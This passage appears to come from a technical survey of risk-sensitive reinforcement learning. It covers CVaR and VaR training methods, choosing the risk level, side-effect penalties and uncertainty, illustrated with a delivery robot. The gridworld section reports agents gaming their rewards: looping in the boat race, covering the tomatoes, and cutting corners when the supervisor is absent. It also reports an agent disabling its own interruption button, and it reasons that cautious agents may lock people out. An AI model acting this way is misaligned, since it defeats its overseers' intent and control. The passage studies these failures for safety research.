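In the maze task, the standard CVaR agent stayed where it was and returned −32 every time. CeSoR's average return was 2 points lower than the risk-neutral agent's, and its tail return was 56 points higher. In a second task, the agent decided how many servers to run for a changing load. CeSoR's average cost was 7% higher than the risk-neutral agent's and its tail cost was 44% lower, while the standard CVaR agent kept a wasteful eight servers running. In a driving task, CeSoR reduced the tail cost by 28%. Caution seems to have worsened average performance in the maze and server tasks, where the risk-neutral agent had the better average.

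The method needs some control over the training conditions. A simulator usually provides this, but a company that trains its robot in a working office can't make people step out of doorways more often.

### Learning the tail from every episode

Luo and Delage try to recover the lost data without touching the environment. Since CVaR is an average of VaRs, their objective can combine two expressions for the same quantity:

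(1 − ω)·CVaR_α(Z) + ω·E[VaR_β(Z)], with β drawn uniformly between 0 and α.

The weight ω doesn't change what the agent is supposed to maximise. It changes how the agent learns, because VaR has a Bellman equation of its own and a program can therefore learn it from single steps. The method works as follows:

1. A critic learns the return at many quantile levels in each state, using quantile regression on all episodes.
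2. For each episode, the program draws a starting level between 0 and α and takes the critic's return at that level as a target.
3. After each step, it subtracts the reward from the target, divides by γ, and looks up the level at which the critic's estimate for the new state reaches what remains.
4. An action gets a positive advantage if the outcome is above the target and a negative one if it is below, with the same lopsided weights as in quantile regression.
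5. The program adds the resulting policy gradient to the usual CVaR gradient. It can reduce ω to zero late in training, which leaves the ordinary CVaR method.

For the robot that keeps getting lost, the target is 0. A successful trip returns 8, which is above the target, so training reinforces it, even though it would never have been among the worst 5%.

Luo and Delage tested this in three simulated tasks with 20 episodes per update and 10 random seeds. In a maze, the shortest path crosses a square whose reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 30. In a lunar landing task, touching down on the right half of the ground adds a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. In a balancing task, moving slightly to the right adds similar but smaller noise at every step. They set α at 0.1 in the maze and 0.2 in the other two, so the standard CVaR gradient used only two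 episodes per update in the maze and four in the others.

The standard method failed to learn a reasonable policy in the maze, where its gradient vanished. The new method quickly settled on the long, safe path. In the landing task, only the new method ended up landing on the left nearly every time, and it had the highest CVaR. In the balancing task, the standard method learned to stay out of the noisy region, but slowly.

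The closest competing method was return capping. With γ = 1, it uses the same reward for reducing the shortfall as Muni and colleagues' method. It learned quickly, but it didn't find the cautious policy in every maze run or consistently avoid the noisy region in the balancing task. It also needs the VaR of the best cautious policy in advance, which was available in the maze but usually isn't. A third method mixes a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one and works mainly when the two agree in most states. In the landing task, it improved only slightly on the standard method.

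These tasks provide little evidence of how much caution reduces average return. Landing on the left instead of the right doesn't reduce it, because the noise the designers added has a mean of zero. The tasks show how reliably each method finds a cautious policy when one is available with little or no loss of average return. Luo and Delage leave open whether the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting policy.

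Known guarantees for learning VaR are much weaker than those for learning an average. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) bounds the total amount by which an agent falls short of the best VaR while it learns. The bound contains the factor (2/κ)^H, where H is the number of steps in an episode and κ is a lower limit on the jumps in the probability distributions. If the smallest jump is 0.05, like the chance of a collision in the hall, the factor is 40 per step, or 64,000 for three steps. The corresponding bounds for average return grow only polynomially with H.

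The reason is that a small error in the estimated probabilities can change VaR sharply. At α = 0.05, the hall's VaR is −20 if 5% of crossings end in a collision and 10 if 4.9% do. The same change moves CVaR only from −20 to −19.4, so the bound shouldn't be assumed to apply to CVaR. The bound is also an upper limit, and Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove the exponential growth.

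### When doing nothing scores best

The robot's choice has been easy so far because the detour never goes wrong. Suppose the detour now includes a lift whose doors close on the robot in 1% of trips, giving a return of −20. The other trips still return 8. The robot can also stay at its depot for a return of 0.

| Risk level | Hall at full speed | Hall slowly | Detour with lift | Stay at the depot |
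|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 7.72 | 0 |
| α = 0.1 | −5 | 3 | 5.2 | 0 |
| α = 0.05 | −20 | −3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| α = 0.02 | −20 | −21 | −6 | 0 |

Once α falls below 0.035, the robot stays at the depot. Over a hundred orders, this avoids one accident on average but gives up 772 points of return, even after subtracting the penalty for that accident. At α = 0.01 or below, raising the reward for a successful delivery from 8 to 1,000 wouldn't change the decision, because the worst 1% of trips are all accidents.

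Whether the robot chooses to do nothing depends on the return for doing nothing. If every undelivered parcel carries a 5-point penalty, the robot keeps working until α falls below about 0.022. Giving the average some weight also makes inaction less likely. At α = 0.02, an equal mix of the average and CVaR gives the detour a score of 0.86, so the robot works, but at α = 0.01 the score is −6.14 and the robot does nothing. Nested CVaR makes inaction more likely because its caution compounds from step to step.

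However, an idle agent hasn't necessarily learned the best policy for its objective. Staying at the depot is the best choice for the robot at α = 0.02. But in the guarded maze, the standard CVaR agent stood still for a CVaR of −32 while CeSoR achieved −7 at the same α, so its inaction was a failure of learning. Raising α is the right response to the robot's idleness, but the maze agent needs a better training method, and raising α instead might give up protection for no good reason.

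### Choosing the risk level

The simplest approach is to fix α in advance, and 0.25 is a common value in locomotion experiments. A schedule that lowers α during training, like Greenberg and colleagues', changes how the agent reaches its final policy, but the designer still has to choose the final value. Training one policy for many values of α, as Choi and colleagues do, lets the designer wait to choose α until the robot is in use.

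Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, instead let α depend on how unfamiliar the current state is. Their method, ARA, uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict its output in the states the agent visits. The prediction error u is small in familiar states and larger in new ones. After dividing u by its running average, the agent sets

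α = e^(−u).

α is 1 in a completely familiar state, about 0.37 at the usual level of error, and 0.05 at three times that level.

They motivate this with a small grid world where wind can push the agent into lava. An agent trained in a light south wind did best with α = 0.5 when that wind grew stronger, but with α = 0.1 in wind from a second direction and 0.9 in wind from a third. This is weak evidence that the best α changes with the wind. In an east wind, failure rates ranged from 34% to 49% across the values of α, but with 100 episodes per value, chance alone would spread ten equally good settings over about 15 percentage points.

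The locomotion experiments are more persuasive, though each used only five random seeds. In a two-legged walking task with obstacles, a fall ends the episode and scores −100. ARA had a quarter as many failures as a risk-neutral agent and a seventh as many as agents with a fixed α. The fixed-α agents therefore fell more often than the neutral one, so constant caution didn't make them safer. But agents with α fixed at 0.5 and 0.75 earned a higher return than ARA.

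Schubert and colleagues also varied the friction and body mass of two simulated robots by up to 20%. On the four-legged robot, ARA's final return was at least 14% higher than any alternative's, and an agent with α = 0.75 earned only about 60% of ARA's return. On the one-legged hopper, α = 0.75 did about as well as ARA, and α = 0.25 did worse. An α tuned on one robot would therefore have been a poor choice for the other.

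ARA has a drawback too. When the four-legged robot's friction and mass stayed constant, the runs that performed worst were also the most cautious. An agent that avoids unfamiliar states doesn't get the experience it needs to learn about them. In an easier walking task, ARA earned about 23% more reward than an agent with α fixed at 0.25, but this closed less than a third of the gap between that agent and the risk-neutral one.

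The designer also has to choose the formula that turns novelty into α. Replacing e^(−u) with 1 − u gave much worse results on the four-legged robot under varying conditions. Since 1 − u is never larger than e^(−u), it is the more cautious formula, and it may have done worse because it was too cautious, already reaching α = 0 at the usual level of error. Schubert and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the exponential formula's greater sensitivity to small errors.

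Novelty is also a poor guide to danger in places the agent knows well. After 10,000 crossings, the hall is familiar, α is close to 1, and the robot goes back to colliding in one delivery out of twenty. Schubert and colleagues expect unfamiliar states to be dangerous partly because the reward penalises failures, so the agent learns to avoid failures and rarely visits states near them. This reasoning applies only if the reward records the failure.

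To pick α deliberately, the designer needs to know roughly how often the bad outcomes happen. If α is below the rate of accidents that no useful policy can avoid, the robot may stay at the depot. The designer also needs to know how much worse those outcomes are than the reward indicates. With a collision rate p no greater than α, the hall's CVaR is

10 − 30p/α,

where 30 is the difference between a clean crossing and a collision. A risk-neutral robot would give the hall the same value if that difference were 30/α. Choosing α = 0.1 is therefore equivalent, for this route, to declaring that a collision is ten times as costly as the reward function makes it.

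Suppose the owner believes that a collision should return −200 instead of −20. The difference from a clean crossing should then be 210, seven times the recorded 30, so the matching risk level is α = 1/7. At that level, the hall's CVaR is −0.5, the same as its average return under the corrected reward. But an owner who can choose 1/7 for this reason already knows the correct return for a collision and could put −200 in the reward directly.

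Correcting the reward is also more precise, because α applies to every outcome in the tail. Suppose another 5% of crossings meet a crowd and return 4, and that this figure is right. Changing the collision return to −200 gives the hall an average of −0.8. Leaving the collision return uncorrected and using CVaR at α = 1/7 gives −2.6, because each delay also counts seven times. A low α suits a designer who suspects that the reward understates all bad outcomes by a similar factor and can't predict which of them will occur.

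## Side effects that the reward records and side effects that it omits

A risk measure changes how much each return counts, so whether caution reduces a side effect depends on how the side effect is related to the return. The side effect may lower the return, tend to occur in episodes where the return is low for other reasons, be unrelated to the return, or make the return more reliable.

### Same returns, same score

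Suppose policies A and B have returns Z_A and Z_B with the same distribution F. A law-invariant risk measure depends only on the distribution, so for some function g

ρ(Z_A) = g(F) = ρ(Z_B).

Policies A and B receive the same score at every risk level and under every distortion function, even if A breaks something in every episode and B never does, because the damage is not an input to g.

If the reward leaves out the potted plants in the hall, the robot earns 10 whether it steers round a plant or knocks it over. Every law-invariant measure gives the two policies the same score, so which one the robot learns depends on incidental details of training.

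Nested risk also depends on when the robot learns what it will earn, so two policies with the same return distribution can have different nested values. But nested risk uses only rewards and transition probabilities. If breaking the plant doesn't change later rewards or give the robot any information about them, the nested values are also equal.

A robot that becomes more cautious can still do less harm, but the proof shows that the risk measure never favours a policy for doing less unrecorded harm. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) warn more broadly in *Conservative Agency* that agents kept from making irrecoverable mistakes during training can still end up with arbitrarily undesirable policies if the objective is wrong.

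### Recorded harm

When the reward records a harm, using CVaR acts like multiplying the harm's cost by 1/α, as it did for collisions, but only if the harm is rare. Suppose all clean episodes return the same amount and a harm costs 30 points. At α = 0.1, the figures are:

| Share of episodes with harm | Drop in average return | Drop in CVaR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 3 | 10 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 15 | 10 |
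| 50% | 15 | 30 | 2 |
| 100% | 30 | 30 | 1 |

The collision in the hall belongs in the second row of the table, and a robot that scrapes the floor on every delivery belongs in the last. If the reward deducts 0.5 for a scrape but the owner would deduct 5, no choice of α makes up the difference, so the owner has to raise the penalty. The reward that Markowitz and colleagues used in Safety Gym also recorded harm, by penalising adverse events.

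### Harm that comes with low returns

This example ignores collisions and assumes that the reward omits the plants. The hall is clear in nine crossings out of ten, and the robot then earns 10 and touches nothing. In the other crossings it gets stuck in a crowd, earns 4, and knocks over a plant half the time. The average return is 9.4, so a risk-neutral robot uses the hall and breaks a plant in 5% of its deliveries. At α = 0.1 the hall's CVaR is 4, so a cautious robot avoids the delays by taking the detour, which returns 8 and happens to break no plants.

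This protection lasts only as long as broken plants and delays occur together. Suppose the robot learns to push its way through a crowd. Doing so returns 9 and knocks over a plant every time. The hall's CVaR rises from 4 to 9, above the detour's 8, so the cautious robot goes back to the hall. It now breaks a plant in 10% of its deliveries, twice the risk-neutral robot's earlier rate. Training itself can break the link between harm and low returns, because it reinforces any change that raises the low returns, whether or not the change also removes the harm.

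Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that methods which penalise risk help an agent avoid side effects that lower its reward, such as getting trapped or damaged, but do not discourage it from breaking vases if the reward has no penalty for that. They did not test this experimentally.

### Harm unrelated to the return

Suppose the robot can travel with its bumper up or down. A lowered bumper scratches doors but has no effect on speed or collisions, and the reward ignores scratches. Scratched doors are then as common in the worst tenth of deliveries, ranked by reward, as in any other tenth.

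The policy gradient leads to the same conclusion. Let S be the direction that makes the robot's bumper choice in an episode more likely, and A(Z) the weight that the risk measure gives to that episode. Since the choice is independent of the return,

E[S·A(Z)] = E[S]·E[A(Z)] = 0,

because S averages to zero. This holds for any α. The bumper setting may drift because each batch is finite, but caution does not push it either way.

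The independence has to hold across routes as well as within each one. If the hall has one door and the detour has three, a robot that switches to the detour to avoid collisions will scratch more doors.

### Harm that makes returns more certain

Caution can also introduce a side effect that a risk-neutral robot would not cause. Suppose the reward once again records collisions, and the robot can lock the building's occupants out of the hall while it crosses. Locking and unlocking the doors takes time, but nobody can step in front of the robot, so its return is 8.2 every time. The reward omits the inconvenience to the occupants.

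| Plan | Average return | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the open hall | 8.5 | −5 |
| Take the detour | 8 | 8 |
| Lock people out and cross | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The risk-neutral robot leaves the doors open because 8.5 is more than 8.2, while the cautious robot locks them on every delivery. A little caution is enough to make the robot lock them. The hall's CVaR is 10 − 1.5/α, which drops below 8.2 once α is less than about 0.83. Under Wang's measure, the robot starts locking the doors at an η of about 0.09, well below the 0.5 that Markowitz and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

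People are a large source of randomness for a robot working among them, so restricting their movements is one way to make returns more predictable. A penalty of slightly more than 0.2 for locking the doors would make this robot take the detour again. But a designer must foresee the locking to penalise it, and may not have seen it in tests with a risk-neutral robot.

### Levels with a hidden score

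AI Safety Gridworlds, the set of test environments in which a hidden performance function represents what the designer wants, contains several of these situations. In the level with the box, nothing happens by chance, so each fixed sequence of moves has exactly one return. All the risk measures rank these sequences by that return, as the average does. A policy that picks among sequences at random can have a spread of returns, but its CVaR cannot exceed its average, and its average cannot exceed the return of the best sequence. The best policy at every α is therefore the shortest path, which pushes the box into the corner.

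Rainbow, one of the two algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested, learns a return distribution as probabilities on 100 fixed returns. It still ignored whether it could move the box back. Rainbow chooses actions by their average return, so this result alone doesn't show how a cautious agent would behave, but the best path would have been the same under CVaR.

In the boat race level, the agent can earn about as much reward without racing as by racing. It should sail clockwise round a track, and it earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in that direction. According to Leike and colleagues, it can earn the same amount by moving back and forth on a single arrow tile. The hidden score counts progress round the track, and both algorithms learned to move back and forth instead of racing.

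The tomato level does involve chance, because each tomato has a 3% probability of drying out at every step. The agent earns reward for each tomato that looks watered. If it stands in a certain cell, which represents putting a bucket over its head, all the tomatoes look watered. Standing there guarantees the highest possible reward, so giving bad outcomes more weight cannot make real watering score higher.

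The off-switch level is closer to locking the doors. On the direct path, the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held in place until the episode ends. If interrupted, it loses 1 point for each of the 100 steps, so its return is −100. A longer path crosses a button that disables the interruption, and the designers don't want the agent to press it. If an uninterrupted direct trip returns r, the direct path averages (r − 100)/2, so a risk-neutral agent presses the button if the detour loses it less than (r + 100)/2 points. An agent with α at or below 0.5 values the direct path at −100, so it presses the button if the detour loses it less than r + 100 points, twice the loss the risk-neutral agent would accept to avoid the interruption.

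That calculation assumes the agent counts interruptions among its own outcomes. In the experiments, A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions because it learned from the move the environment carried out instead of the one the agent had chosen. A cautious agent that learns the same way might be indifferent too.

#### Harm that the reward records only sometimes

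In the absent supervisor level, the agent loses 30 points for stepping on a tile on the short path if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of all episodes. The hidden score deducts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there. The agent can see whether the supervisor is present, so it can take the long path under supervision and the short one otherwise. This earns at least as much reward in every episode as always taking the long path, so a coherent risk measure never scores always taking the long path higher. Both algorithms learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent.

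Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections that the agent cannot predict, which would deter a cautious agent more easily than a risk-neutral one. If the short path saves k points, a risk-neutral agent stays off the tile when inspections happen in more than k/30 of episodes. An agent with α = 0.1 stays off it when they happen in more than k/300, because a penalty that falls on so few episodes counts ten times as much. An owner who can check only a small sample of a robot's deliveries could use this approach, as long as the robot can't tell which ones will be checked.

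#### Recorded harm without a tail

The reward in the lava level records falling into the lava, so the level has no specification gap. The agent learns to cross a bridge over a lava lake, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. Rainbow averaged −72.5 in the test, and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. Leike and colleagues suggest a risk-sensitive policy that stays as far from the lava as it can on the training map.

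Applying a risk measure to returns from training would not necessarily produce that policy. The training map never changes, so a path along the edge of the lava always earns the same return there, and the return distribution includes no falls. Caution matters only if returns vary, for example because moves sometimes go astray or because there are several possible maps. Exploration adds random moves during training, but Rainbow gradually reduced them to 1%.

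Leike and colleagues see a reason to work on specification gaps before problems like the lava. An agent that copes better with a changed map earns more reward, so it has an incentive to improve, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

The conclusions about cautious agents on these levels come from reasoning about the levels' rules, not from measured behaviour. Leike et al., Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. all tested agents that maximise an average, so none of their papers tests a risk-averse agent on side effects that its reward omits. A direct test would need a level with random returns, several values of α, and a count of the harm that the agent never observes. The door-locking case would be the most informative to build, because the theory predicts more harm there as α falls.

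### Penalties for lost options

Other methods add the missing record to the reward, without asking the designer to list everything that could break. Relative reachability, the distance measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises the agent for making states harder to reach. If the agent would need n′ steps to reach a state from the baseline and now needs n, that state adds

max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n)

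to the penalty, which averages over all states. A box in a corner can never get back to the middle of the room, so n is infinite for every state with the box there, γ^n is 0, and each such state adds nearly 1 if it was easy to reach before.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, measures changes in what the agent could achieve for a set of auxiliary reward functions. For action a in state s, the agent receives

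r(s, a) − β · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here Qᵢ is the best return the agent could still collect under the i-th auxiliary reward, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the robot has ten auxiliary goals worth 1 each, and two of them require an intact plant. The penalty for breaking the plant is then 0.2β.

The auxiliary rewards can be random. Turner and colleagues argue that many goals depend on the same things, so an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will usually also stay able to pursue the goal the designer should have specified. Spilt paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. They used 30 random auxiliary rewards by default, but as few as five were enough.

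Tests of the method used five small grid levels. In each, the agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score deducted 2 for a side effect. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

| Level | Ordinary Q-learning | Relative reachability | AUP with a model | AUP without a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't push a crate into a corner | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Don't bump into a person | no | yes | yes | yes |
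| Don't disable the off-switch | no | no | yes | no |
| Don't rescue a vase and then put it back to break | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Don't block a pallet on its way to a person | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Relative reachability does not penalise disabling the off-switch, because it penalises only lost options, and an agent that prevents its own shutdown gains options. AUP penalises gains as well as losses. However, the AUP agent in the fourth column had a perfect model of each level and looked nine steps ahead. The version without a model compared only the immediate effect of each action, and disabling the switch one step before it matters has little immediate effect. If the weight β is above 1, the agent never finishes its task, because finishing ends the episode and with it every auxiliary goal.

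Krakovna and colleagues give the agent a bonus for the tasks it could still do after the current one. Each future task is to reach some state, and all states are equally likely. An agent with this bonus alone took the sushi off the conveyor belt, because later tasks involving the sushi would be impossible once a customer ate it. The full method therefore counts a future task only to the extent that the agent could also have done it after following a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. If the agent would need n steps to complete the task and an agent that had followed the baseline would need n′, the task is worth γ raised to the larger of the two. In deterministic environments, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the agent gains nothing by interfering with other events in these environments, but their proof does not cover random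 ones.

With exact calculation, the full method caused no side effects in the levels with a vase, with one box, and with two boxes and two coins. Ordinary Q-learning caused one side effect per episode in each of the first two levels and two in the third. A simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state protected the vase but not the boxes. Pushing a box in either direction makes the starting state unreachable, so the agent loses the whole bonus either way and has no reason to choose the less harmful push. When a neural network replaced the exact calculation, the full method caused 0.12 side effects per episode with the vase, 0.22 with one box and 0.53 with two boxes. With three boxes, the exact version ran out of memory, while the neural network version caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for ordinary Q-learning.

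The choice of baseline still matters for delayed harm. An agent has to open the door of a house to go to the shop, and if it doesn't close the door behind it, wind will knock over a vase. Some methods compare the agent at each step with what would happen if it did nothing from then on. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with an agent that has done nothing since the start of the episode and so never opened the door. For relative reachability, this baseline brings back the problem of the rescued vase on the conveyor belt, so neither baseline is right for every task.

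Penalties like these can work together with a risk measure. Suppose the robot now loses 2 points for breaking a plant, which happens in 1% of crossings. The penalty lowers the average by only 0.02, but it lowers CVaR at α = 0.1 by up to 0.2, because the reward now records the harm. The drop reaches the full 0.2 only if those episodes are among the worst tenth.

### Losses to other people

Locking the hall can avoid all of these penalties. The robot can unlock the doors at any time, so it keeps nearly all of its own options, and only other people lose theirs. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) criticize earlier methods for this in *Be Considerate*. When their agent finishes, they add to its reward an estimate of the return others can still achieve, multiplied by a caring coefficient. With a coefficient of 1, the robot would stop locking the hall if each crossing lowered the occupants'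 combined return by more than 0.2 points.

In one experiment, two agents share a workshop and need the same key to build a box. An agent that ignores the other leaves with the key and gets a return of −24, while the other gets −123. With a coefficient between about 0.011 and 1, the agent puts the key back on its way out, which lowers its own return to −25 and raises the other's to −33.

A coefficient that is too high also causes problems. In another example, the shortest path runs through a garden whose owner loses 20 points when someone walks through. The agent takes this path when its coefficient for the owner is 0 and walks around the garden when the coefficient is 1. When the coefficient is 10, the agent spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

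Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also offer a worst-case version, which replaces the average of the possible returns for others with the lowest one. When the agent has to leave a doll somewhere for the next user, the average version places it close to most of the possible users, while the worst-case version places it to make the farthest user's walk as short as possible. The worst-case version applies caution to a quantity that includes harm to others, so it counts a bad outcome for somebody else as a bad outcome. But the method requires the agent to know what other people might want and how well they could achieve it, and the paper leaves open how to obtain that information.

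### Limits on the tail of a separate cost

If a designer can detect a harm but doesn't know how to price it against the task, a separate cost signal is another option. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, maximises the average return subject to a limit on the CVaR of the cost. Since a high cost is bad, CVaR here is the average cost over the most costly fraction α of episodes. During training, the agent maximises

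average return − β × (CVaR of cost − limit),

and the program adjusts β, as in the constrained methods that limit average cost.

If a collision has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the hall has an average cost of 0.05 and a CVaR of 0.5 at α = 0.1. The hall therefore meets a limit of 0.1 on average cost but exceeds the same limit on CVaR. The robot remains risk-neutral about its return, so it doesn't avoid a route just because deliveries there are sometimes slow.

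The CVaR has to come from a learned estimate. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes a version that assumes the cost follows a bell curve and adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. For the hall at α = 0.1, this gives 0.05 + 1.755 × 0.218 = 0.43. The true value is 0.5, so with a limit of 0.45 the robot would use the hall when it shouldn't. A later version of WCSAC learns the quantiles of the cost instead. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that this method still sets β from its own estimate of the risk. If it underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small and the agent exceeds the limit.

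The agent can also be too cautious to learn, like agents that train on the CVaR of their return. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the guarded maze to use a cost separate from the reward. The short path costs 2, or 20 if the guard is there, and the long path always costs 4. The limit is 5 and α is 0.05. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which is within the limit, but 20 in its worst 5% of episodes. An agent with a limit on average cost took the short path in all ten training runs. WCSAC found the long path in six runs, and in only three when the chance of a guard was 10%. In the other runs it got stuck and took neither path.

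McCarthy and colleagues' own method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), found the long path in ten and eight runs. It trains several cost estimators from different starting weights and treats their disagreement as a sign that the agent has more to learn. While exploring, it shifts each action towards places where, given that disagreement, the reward might be high and the cost might be low. The policy it is learning must still meet the CVaR limit, but ORAC does not guarantee that the agent will stay within that limit during training.

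They also compared the methods on two simulated robot tasks and a task in which an agent controls a building's heating and battery during power cuts. The cost in the robot tasks counts collisions and similar events, and the cost in the building task measures how far the temperature is from comfortable. The last column shows the average over the worst half of episodes in the robot tasks and the worst 5% in the building task.

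| Task | Agent | Reward | Average cost | Cost in the worst episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals (limit 10) | Limit on average cost | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 |
| | WCSAC | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| | ORAC | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| Press buttons (limit 10) | Limit on average cost | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| | WCSAC | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| | ORAC | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Run a building (limit 720) | Limit on average cost | −606 | 773 | 861 |
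| | WCSAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| | ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

In the robot tasks, the limit on tail cost cut the cost by more than half and reduced reward only a little. In the building task, it more than doubled the penalty for drawing electricity from the grid. But the agent with a limit on average cost exceeded even that easier limit in all three tasks, which accounts for part of the gap between the two agents. The differences in reward between ORAC and WCSAC in the robot tasks are smaller than the variation between training runs.

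Other comparisons of WCSAC are mixed. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, the bell-curve version stayed within the CVaR limit in every training run on two of four simulated locomotion tasks. A competing method, OQ-SAC, stayed within it in every run on three tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) used WCSAC in Safety Gym with α = 0.9, which makes it almost risk-neutral, because that setting had given the best results on both reward and cost. Concentrating on the tail evidently doesn't always help, even when the cost signal records the harm correctly.

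A cost signal also covers only the harm that someone has chosen to log. A limit of 0.1 on the CVaR of the delivery robot's collisions rules out the open hall. The detour and the locked hall both have a cost of zero. The robot maximises its average return among the remaining plans, so it locks everybody out of the hall for a return of 8.2 instead of taking the detour for a return of 8.

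## Uncertainty about the environment and about the reward

The methods described so far draw bad outcomes from a return distribution that the agent has learned or a designer has modelled. That distribution may omit hazards the agent has never met, and it omits any harm the reward doesn't measure. An agent can allow for both gaps by treating its uncertainty about the environment and the reward as another source of bad outcomes.

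### Chance and ignorance

More crossings reduce the robot's uncertainty about the collision rate (epistemic uncertainty) but not the chance of a collision itself (aleatoric uncertainty). After ten crossings without a collision, the estimated rate is zero, so the hall scores 10 at any α. A risk measure that uses only this estimate therefore makes the robot cautious only after it has hit somebody.

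Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, replace the single estimate with a credal set, which contains every probability that the data leave plausible. In their driving experiment, a crash rate is plausible if it makes the data at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting rate does. After n clean crossings the best-fitting rate is 0, which makes the data certain, while a rate of p gives them probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate is therefore

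1 − 0.15^(1/n).

The worst plausible rate is 85% after one clean crossing, 17% after ten and 1.9% after a hundred. The agent assumes this rate and then applies CVaR. After ten clean crossings, the hall's CVaR at α = 0.1 is −20, because at a 17% rate the worst tenth of outcomes are all −20, so the robot takes the detour. It would need 284 clean crossings in a row before the hall scored better than the detour.

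In the experiment, a car has to reach a goal on a small grid. It loses 1 point for each step, gains 40 for reaching the goal, and loses 8 if it crashes, which ends the drive. The direct route takes 8 steps and passes through three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives on it end in a crash (1 − 0.9³). This route still averages 20.4 points, while a safe detour of 26 steps always earns 14. The car plans from a fixed set of records, with 1,000 observations of every ordinary cell and between 1 and 50 of each hazard cell.

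A planner that maximised the average return crashed in 27% of drives. A second planner, which maximised CVaR at α = 0.1 using the observed crash rates, also drove into the hazard as long as the records contained no crash there. With three observations per cell, the records for a straight run through the hazard have a 39% chance of containing no crash. The planner that assumed the worst plausible rates never crashed, however few observations it had. Once the hazard was well sampled, both CVaR planners took the detour, because crashes then made up the entire worst tenth of outcomes on the straight route.

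The detour lowers the average by 6.4 points per drive, and choosing it requires plenty of data about it. With 1,000 clean observations per cell, the worst plausible chance of a crash somewhere on the detour is 4.6%. With 100, it would be 38%, and the detour would look dangerous too.

Caution about an unknown environment doesn't replace caution about chance. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that averages over chance but applies CVaR to its uncertainty about the environment. They prove that the average amount by which this agent undervalues a given policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. For a robot that has seen collisions in 5% of N crossings, this amount is about 11.5/√N, using a normal approximation at α = 0.1. After 100 crossings it is 1.15 points, enough to make the robot take the detour.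 With data from about 530 crossings it falls below half a point, so the robot, which now has a better estimate of the risk, goes back to the hall and collides in one delivery out of twenty.

### Driving fast with few crashes

In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) apply one risk measure to both kinds of uncertainty. They trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast over rough ground. Every crash during training can damage the car, and somebody has to reset it afterward.

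The method trains several critics independently, and each learns a full return distribution on a fixed grid, as C51 does. The critics tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree elsewhere. The method pools their distributions, and the actor maximises the CVaR of the pool. Suppose four of five critics predict that the hall returns 10 for certain, while the fifth predicts a collision, with a return of −20, half the time. At α = 0.1, their separate CVaRs average 4. In the pool, a collision has a 10% probability, so the CVaR is −20. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the pool's CVaR is never higher than the average of the separate ones, so disagreement can only make the agent more cautious.

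The training loss also supports this by pushing the critics to predict a wide spread of returns for actions the car hasn't tried, such as driving above its current speed limit. The speed limit helps too, because it starts low and the program raises it only when that improves the CVaR.

The table shows results from simulated driving. A failure is a rollover, which ends the episode with no reward. SAC is the standard risk-neutral algorithm, and WCSAC limits the CVaR of a cost.

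| Agent | Failures, flat ground | Final speed (m/s) | Failures, bumpy ground | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| WCSAC | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without ignorance | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without speed limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

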